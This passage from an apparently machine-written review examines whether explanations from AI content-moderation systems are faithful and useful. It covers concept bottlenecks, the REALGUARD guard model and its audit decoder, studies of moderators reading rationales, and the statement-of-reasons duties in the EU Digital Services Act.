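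Using the solver raised GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy on airline baggage fees from 38% to 100%. When classifying workplace situations as safe or unsafe, the four models scored 93% to 97% with the solver and 95% to 96% without it. The solver can calculate with a fact such as a bag's weight. In the workplace cases, most of the decision is a judgement, such as whether a remark demeans a colleague, and the model has already made that judgement when it fills in the list. Nair and colleagues accept that the solver adds less when a policy depends on such judgements.

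### Concepts that a developer can adjust

A concept bottleneck computes the label from numbers inside the model instead of yes-or-no answers. Each number measures one concept that a person can interpret, such as how insulting a comment is. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) traces the design to Koh and colleagues in 2020, and describes how a person can intervene by correcting a concept's value. In an invented example, a comment scores 0.9 for insult and 0.5 for naming a group:

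score = 2.0 × 0.9 + 1.0 × 0.5 − 1.5 = 0.8

This score means the comment has a 69% probability of being toxic. If a moderator decides the comment isn't an insult and sets that concept to zero, the score drops to −1.0 and the probability to 27%.

*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) names two common weaknesses of the design, lower accuracy and concept leakage. Leakage means a concept's value carries information that its name doesn't cover. For example, training might make the insult score slightly higher whenever a comment contains the word "liberals". The label would still depend only on the concepts, but "insult" would no longer describe what the score measures.

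Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026) applied a concept bottleneck to toxicity in *Gated Concept Adapters*. They attached small modules to several layers of ModernBERT, an encoder, and trained the model to predict toxicity from the modules' outputs alone. Compared with an ordinary ModernBERT, the bottleneck reduced F1 only slightly, from 0.716 to 0.708 for toxicity and from 0.594 to 0.579 on average over six kinds of abuse. The drop was larger for a task with 28 emotions, where the average F1 fell from 0.523 to 0.459.

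The concepts were named only after training. Two language models proposed names from the phrases that activated each concept most strongly, and a third chose between them. Each name is therefore a post-hoc rationale for a number. Ranjbar and colleagues say that the names help with inspection but may not describe a concept cleanly.

One test of whether the model uses the concepts was to set the ten that most supported a toxic label to zero. The probability of "toxic" fell by 0.347 on average, compared with 0.003 when ten random concepts were removed. The random comparison is weak because ten concepts held about 96% of the total activation, so a random ten would mostly be inactive. Removing other active concepts would be a harder test. Neither test could show whether the concepts are named correctly.

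The bottleneck does let developers adjust a finished model. Ranjbar and colleagues trained a small set of multipliers, one for each concept and label, to make the model less sensitive to identity swaps. The average change in the toxicity score after a swap fell from 0.448 to 0.236. The model got better at ranking harmless comments that mention a group below toxic comments that don't, but worse at ranking toxic comments that mention a group above harmless ones that don't. F1 also fell by about one point. Training set the multipliers automatically, so developers could make this trade-off without knowing what any concept meant.

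### Reasoning in hidden states

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) take the opposite approach in *REALGUARD*, removing the written reasons from a guard model's decision. They started from GuardReasoner and, during training, replaced its written reasoning one task at a time, first for harmful requests, then for refusals, then for harmful responses. The finished model, REALGUARD, feeds its hidden state, the list of numbers it has just computed, back in as its next input. It repeats this up to six times, stopping earlier if it predicts that the reasoning should end, and then writes the labels. The largest version averages 1.6 repetitions.

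When an auditor wants an explanation, a second model, the audit decoder, writes one from the conversation and the hidden states. The decoder learned from shortened versions of the traces that GPT-4o wrote to train GuardReasoner. Liu and colleagues kept the decoder's errors from changing the guard during this training. This protects the guard's accuracy, but the guard was not trained to keep its reasons in a form the decoder could read. The training data contained no record of what the hidden states meant, so the decoder learned to write what GPT-4o would have written.

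The main test of the explanations is label recovery. A judge model, Qwen3.5-27B, reads the conversation and the explanation, then predicts the label. It may be able to work out the label from the conversation alone. Liu and colleagues compare its prediction with the correct label, not with the label REALGUARD gave. An explanation can therefore score well by supporting the correct label, even where REALGUARD was wrong. The judge also rates whether each explanation is acceptable for an audit. The table shows the results for the largest guard, in percent.

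| What the decoder received | Label recovery (F1) | Acceptable explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and hidden states | 83.9 | 87.7 |
| Hidden states only | 82.1 | 59.0 |
| Conversation only | 82.3 | 83.8 |

A decoder that never received the hidden states did almost as well as one that did, so an explanation can be acceptable without containing any information about how the guard reached its label. The hidden states alone were enough to recover most labels, but recovering a label doesn't reveal the reasons for it. Human raters agreed with about 95% of the judge's decisions, which supports the ratings but doesn't show whether the explanations are faithful.

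In one case, a user asked "Is digoxen fatal?", apparently meaning digoxin, a heart drug that can kill in overdose. The chatbot answered that it isn't fatal. REALGUARD wrongly labelled the response unharmful, and the decoder generated the explanation that the response "provides factual information without any negative implications". An auditor who didn't know the drug would have had no reason to question the label.

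That explanation might still be faithful, since the guard may have treated the false claim as a fact. But the decoder could have written the same sentence from the conversation alone. To test this, researchers could give the decoder the same conversation with hidden states from a case the guard labelled harmful, and see whether the explanation changes. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that useful explanations don't establish causal faithfulness.

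### Accuracy, cost and auditability

REALGUARD is the most attractive of these designs on speed and accuracy alone. Its largest version averaged an F1 of 84.9% and took 57 milliseconds per input, compared with 84.0% and 792 milliseconds for GuardReasoner. An explanation adds about 245 milliseconds, and only when someone asks for it. A matched model that Liu and colleagues trained on labels alone scored 83.0%, so the hidden reasoning seems to have helped. However, Na found that label-only training could match written reasoning in a smaller guard. REALGUARD's explanations also give an auditor no more assurance about what caused a label than other explanations written on request.

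Separate answers give more assurance at a modest price. On HateCheck, Jev's cost per 1,000 texts rose from 3.3 to 5.4 cents, with almost no delay. The extra questions raised the cost of the commercial models by about 7% and did not change GPT-6 Sol's accuracy on HateCheck. The larger risk is that accuracy falls on other data, so a service would have to compare both methods on posts labelled under its own policy. Nair and colleagues' solver roughly doubled the number of tokens for the workplace cases without improving the labels. For baggage fees, it cut the number of tokens by about 90% because the model no longer had to read a long policy each time.

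Auditors also need a correct answer to compare with each recorded answer. Narrow questions help because a person can more easily check whether a policy lists political beliefs than whether a concept called "insult" measures only insults. But models answer some questions much more accurately than others. On HateCheck, every decision model that Paschalides and colleagues tested identified the group in a text with an F1 above 0.92, while none exceeded 0.70 on whether abuse was aimed at a whole group or an individual member.

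Paschalides and colleagues' datasets had no human answers to the questions in the rules, so they could trace a wrong label to the answers that produced it but couldn't always tell which answer was mistaken. They therefore advise against treating the recorded answers as verified reasons for punishing a user. A service could collect human answers for a sample of its own posts, starting with those where reversing one answer would change the label.

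## Do explanations help the people who read them?

Moderators read a rationale to decide whether a post breaks the policy, users read it to decide whether to appeal, and auditors read it to learn how the system works. A rationale that played no part in the label can still help moderators and users, as long as it doesn't persuade them to accept a wrong label. *Algorithmic gatekeepers*, the European civil society group ECNL's review of more than 200 papers, lists helping moderators and giving clearer explanations among the most promising uses of language models in moderation. In experiments, the benefit has depended on the form of the explanation and on whether the label was right.

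### Professional moderators at Snapchat

Few published studies involve professional moderators. In *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) recruited 25 of them from Snapchat. Each judged 2,400 English posts, 800 in each of three settings. In one setting, they saw only the post. In another, they also saw a generic explanation, the text of the rule that the post supposedly broke. In the third, they saw the post with a structured explanation, which highlighted words in the post and named their role. For "immigrants are parasites", it would mark "immigrants" as the target and protected characteristic, and "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison.

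| Result | Generic explanation | Structured explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in time per post | +0.02 seconds | −1.34 seconds |
| Moderators who became significantly faster | 20% | 36% |
| Moderators who became significantly slower | 28% | 12% |
| Moderators who said they used it consistently | 8% | 60% |
| Moderators who preferred it | 8% | 84% |

The moderators spent about 18 seconds on a post, and structured explanations cut that time by 7.4%. In eight hours of uninterrupted work, they could judge about 1,710 posts instead of 1,590. Neither kind of explanation changed accuracy significantly.

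Generic explanations probably failed because they gave the moderators no new information. Professionals already know the policy, and a paragraph about dehumanising speech doesn't show which words in the post might be dehumanising. A structured explanation highlights those words. The highlighting alone might account for the gain, and a fourth setting with highlights but no named roles would test this. All three moderators who slowed down with structured explanations had started with them, so they may still have been getting used to unfamiliar posts.

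Calabrese and colleagues took these explanations from human annotations because the best available model had an F1 of only 53% at producing them. To imitate a fallible model, they added false explanations to the 10% of posts that were harmless and to another 10% that were hateful. The moderators' accuracy did not fall significantly on either group. But an explanation that marks the wrong words in a hateful post still supports the correct label, so only the harmless posts tested whether a false explanation could lead a professional to choose the wrong label. Moderators saved time with explanations that were mostly accurate, and they might save none with a model that is often wrong.

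### What highlighted words change

*Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (2024) describes a pilot in which Google tested model-generated highlights on live work. A language model listed keywords that explained its verdict, and the review tool highlighted them in the content. Over two weeks, the raters' recall rose by 9 percentage points and their precision by 11, with no significant change in speed. The raters were volunteers, and Google compared their results with their own from the previous two weeks, so practice or an easier mix of posts may explain part of the gain. *Hate Explained*, a study with 100 participants, found that tags naming a post's intent also made people more accurate.

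Highlights may make the work less distressing too. In *Towards Conceptualization of "Fair Explanation"* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2023), 283 crowdworkers stood in for moderators and judged 12 tweets that a classifier had flagged as anti-Asian hate, half of them wrongly. On a scale from 6 to 30, negative feelings rose by an average of 1.7 points with highlighted words and 3.4 points with no explanation. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that, with highlights, readers could look at a few words without taking in the whole sentence. Doing so would be risky with sarcasm or with a post that quotes abuse to condemn it.

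A third group received a reworded tweet that the classifier no longer flagged. Their agreement with prejudiced statements about Asian people rose by 0.19 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.10 in the group without explanations. One rewording removed only the hashtag "#ChineseVirus" and left the insult, so readers may have concluded that the insult was acceptable. These effects are small, but they suggest that an explanation can influence readers' attitudes as well as their decisions.

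### Convincing explanations for wrong labels

*Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation* (Wang, Hee and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations can mislead readers. The researchers chose 100 tweets from the HateXplain dataset and had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, argue both that each tweet was hateful and that it wasn't. The original annotators had disagreed about half of the tweets. Some of the study's 2,400 crowdworkers rated how hateful a tweet was, from 1 to 5, without an explanation. Others first read GPT-3's argument that it was hateful, its argument that it wasn't, or both. The table shows the average ratings, grouped by the dataset's label.

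| Explanation | Non-hateful tweets | Hateful tweets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.16 | 3.96 |
| Why the tweet is hateful | 3.64 | 3.94 |
| Why the tweet is not hateful | 2.73 | 3.57 |
| Both | 3.14 | 3.97 |

A one-sided explanation for the wrong label moved readers' average rating toward that label by 0.4 to 0.5 points. Readers rated hateful tweets less hateful after reading explanations of why the tweets were harmless, even though they gave those explanations only 2.33 out of 5 for persuasiveness. When GPT-3 wrote its argument step by step, explanations for the wrong label had smaller effects that were not statistically significant.

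Wang and colleagues also report that explanations led people to misclassify about 20% of tweets. They counted a tweet as misclassified when the majority label of three people who read the explanation differed from that of three other people who had read no explanation. Some of these differences would have occurred without the explanations. If each person has a 70% chance of calling a tweet hateful, two groups of three will reach different majorities 34% of the time. The shifts in average ratings are therefore better evidence that the explanations influenced readers.

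Pairs of step-by-step arguments, one for each label, led to fewer misclassifications than one-sided explanations. They were also long, at 173 words on average, and 69 of the 300 people who received them didn't scroll far enough to read both.

Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) later tested two-sided help with legal categories in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*. They asked 450 people in Germany to report illegal posts in a mock social media feed and choose the law that each post broke. One group received a single AI suggestion with a rationale, another received AI arguments for and against several laws, and a third received no help. Each person with AI help received correct help on one illegal post and wrong help on another.

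When the help was correct, 86.7% of people chose the right law with the single suggestion and 82.0% with the arguments, a difference that could be due to chance. When it was wrong, the figures were 46.0% and 74.0%, even though the arguments had favoured the wrong law. The arguments helped most when the wrong law was similar to the right one. On these figures, both designs lead to equally many correct choices when a share *e* of the help is wrong:

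86.7(1 − e) + 46e = 82(1 − e) + 74e

This gives *e* ≈ 14%, so the single suggestion does better only if the assistant is wrong less often than that. Decisions were also faster when the single suggestion was correct, with a median of 204 seconds against 236. Neither kind of help improved the reasons people wrote in their reports.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an annotation experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion if doing so took extra work or if they had a favourable view of AI. In a hiring task with 752 participants, *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) found that displaying an AI's reasoning increased people's trust in the AI but led them to use less of the knowledge that only they had. A moderator might likewise overlook what they know about local slang or a running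 joke between two users.

### Can readers tell when an explanation is wrong?

For *Assessing the trustworthiness and acceptability of explanations for machine learning*, a master's thesis at LUT University in Finland, Aziz (2026) had eight people rate explanations of 100 hate speech classifications. When the classification was wrong, their trust was 96% to 98% as high as when it was right. Eight people are too few to generalise from, however many ratings each one gives.

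The thesis also reports almost no correlation (r below 0.03) between readers' ratings of faithfulness and measured faithfulness. However, Aziz measured faithfulness against words that human annotators had highlighted in HateXplain. Matching those words is a sign of plausibility rather than faithfulness, so the result can't show whether readers recognise a faithful explanation.

In another study, *Explain the Flag* (2026), 18 annotators did give explanations of wrong labels lower scores for content, though the writing was still fluent. The annotators had helped to build the test set, so they may have had firmer views of their own about what counted as hate speech. A service could encourage moderators to judge independently by having them choose a label before they read the explanation.

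### What EU law requires

Article 17 of the Digital Services Act (Council of the EU, 2022) requires hosting services in the European Union to give "a clear and specific statement of reasons" when they restrict content or an account because the content is illegal or breaks their terms. The duty covers removing or demoting a post, stopping payments and suspending an account. It doesn't cover deceptive high-volume commercial content, or users whose contact details the service doesn't know. The table applies the main requirements to a hypothetical removal of "Stop confusing liberals with facts".

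| What the statement must contain | Invented example |
|---|---|
| The restriction and, where relevant, its territory and duration | We have permanently removed your comment in all countries. |
| The facts and circumstances behind the decision | A user reported the comment, which says that facts confuse liberals. |
| Any use of automated means | A language model made the decision. |
| The legal or contractual ground, and why the content is incompatible with it | Rule 3 forbids demeaning people for their political beliefs. The comment implies that liberals cannot handle facts. |
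| Ways to challenge the decision | You can complain to us, use an out-of-court dispute body or go to court. |

Nothing on this list describes the model's internal process. The ground for a decision is a claim about the comment and the rule, which a user can dispute by arguing, for example, that the comment was a joke. A description of the process is a claim about the model, for instance that the word "liberals" raised the probability of "toxic" from 0.30 to 0.80. That could be true of a comment that breaks no rule, so it wouldn't justify a removal.

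The law does ask for the facts and the ground "relied on", so a service arguably can't decide first and then cite whatever rule fits. If one model removed the comment because of a single word and another model then found a matching rule, the service would struggle to show that it had relied on that rule. The service could instead have a person decide, before the removal, whether the comment breaks rule 3. It would then have based its decision on the stated ground, even if the model had flagged the comment for another reason.

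GFF, a German civil rights organisation, argues in a complaint about YouTube that users often can't tell why a post broke the rules and so can't contest a mistake. When users do complain, Article 20 requires online platforms, except small ones, to have qualified staff supervise the outcome rather than leave it to automation alone.

Auditors can read statements of reasons in a public database, but it doesn't include the content that platforms restricted, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Auditors can use the database to count how often a platform cites a rule, but not to check whether a post broke it. The counts may also be hard to interpret, because *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) found signs that the database's categories fit platforms' own terms poorly. Auditors get some information about the systems themselves under Article 15, which requires all but small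 services to publish indicators of their automated tools' accuracy and possible error rate at least once a year.

### Checking a post or diagnosing a model

A moderator can use a rationale to check a post even if it doesn't reflect how the model reached its label, because the evidence is in the post and the policy. Suppose a rationale identifies 腩 as a pun on "man". A moderator who didn't know the pun can look it up and decide whether it makes the comment an insult.

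*ComplLLM* (2026) offers evidence that such pointers can help even when they don't explain a model's decision. In its experiment, 232 crowdworkers judged whether conversations with a chatbot were toxic, after seeing the verdict of one demographic group of annotators. Their accuracy was 49.8% with that verdict alone and 60.9% when they also received short descriptions of cues that the group tended to miss. A prediction from a stronger model, without reasons, didn't help (48.2%).

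A developer can't rely on a model's explanations to learn why it makes mistakes, because an explanation may cite a rule that had nothing to do with the mistake. Liu and colleagues, who built REALGUARD, warn that its audit explanations may mislead and should assist reviewers, not replace their judgement. An auditor who suspects that a model treats groups unequally can use its rationales as leads, but needs identity swaps to test whether the group changes the label.
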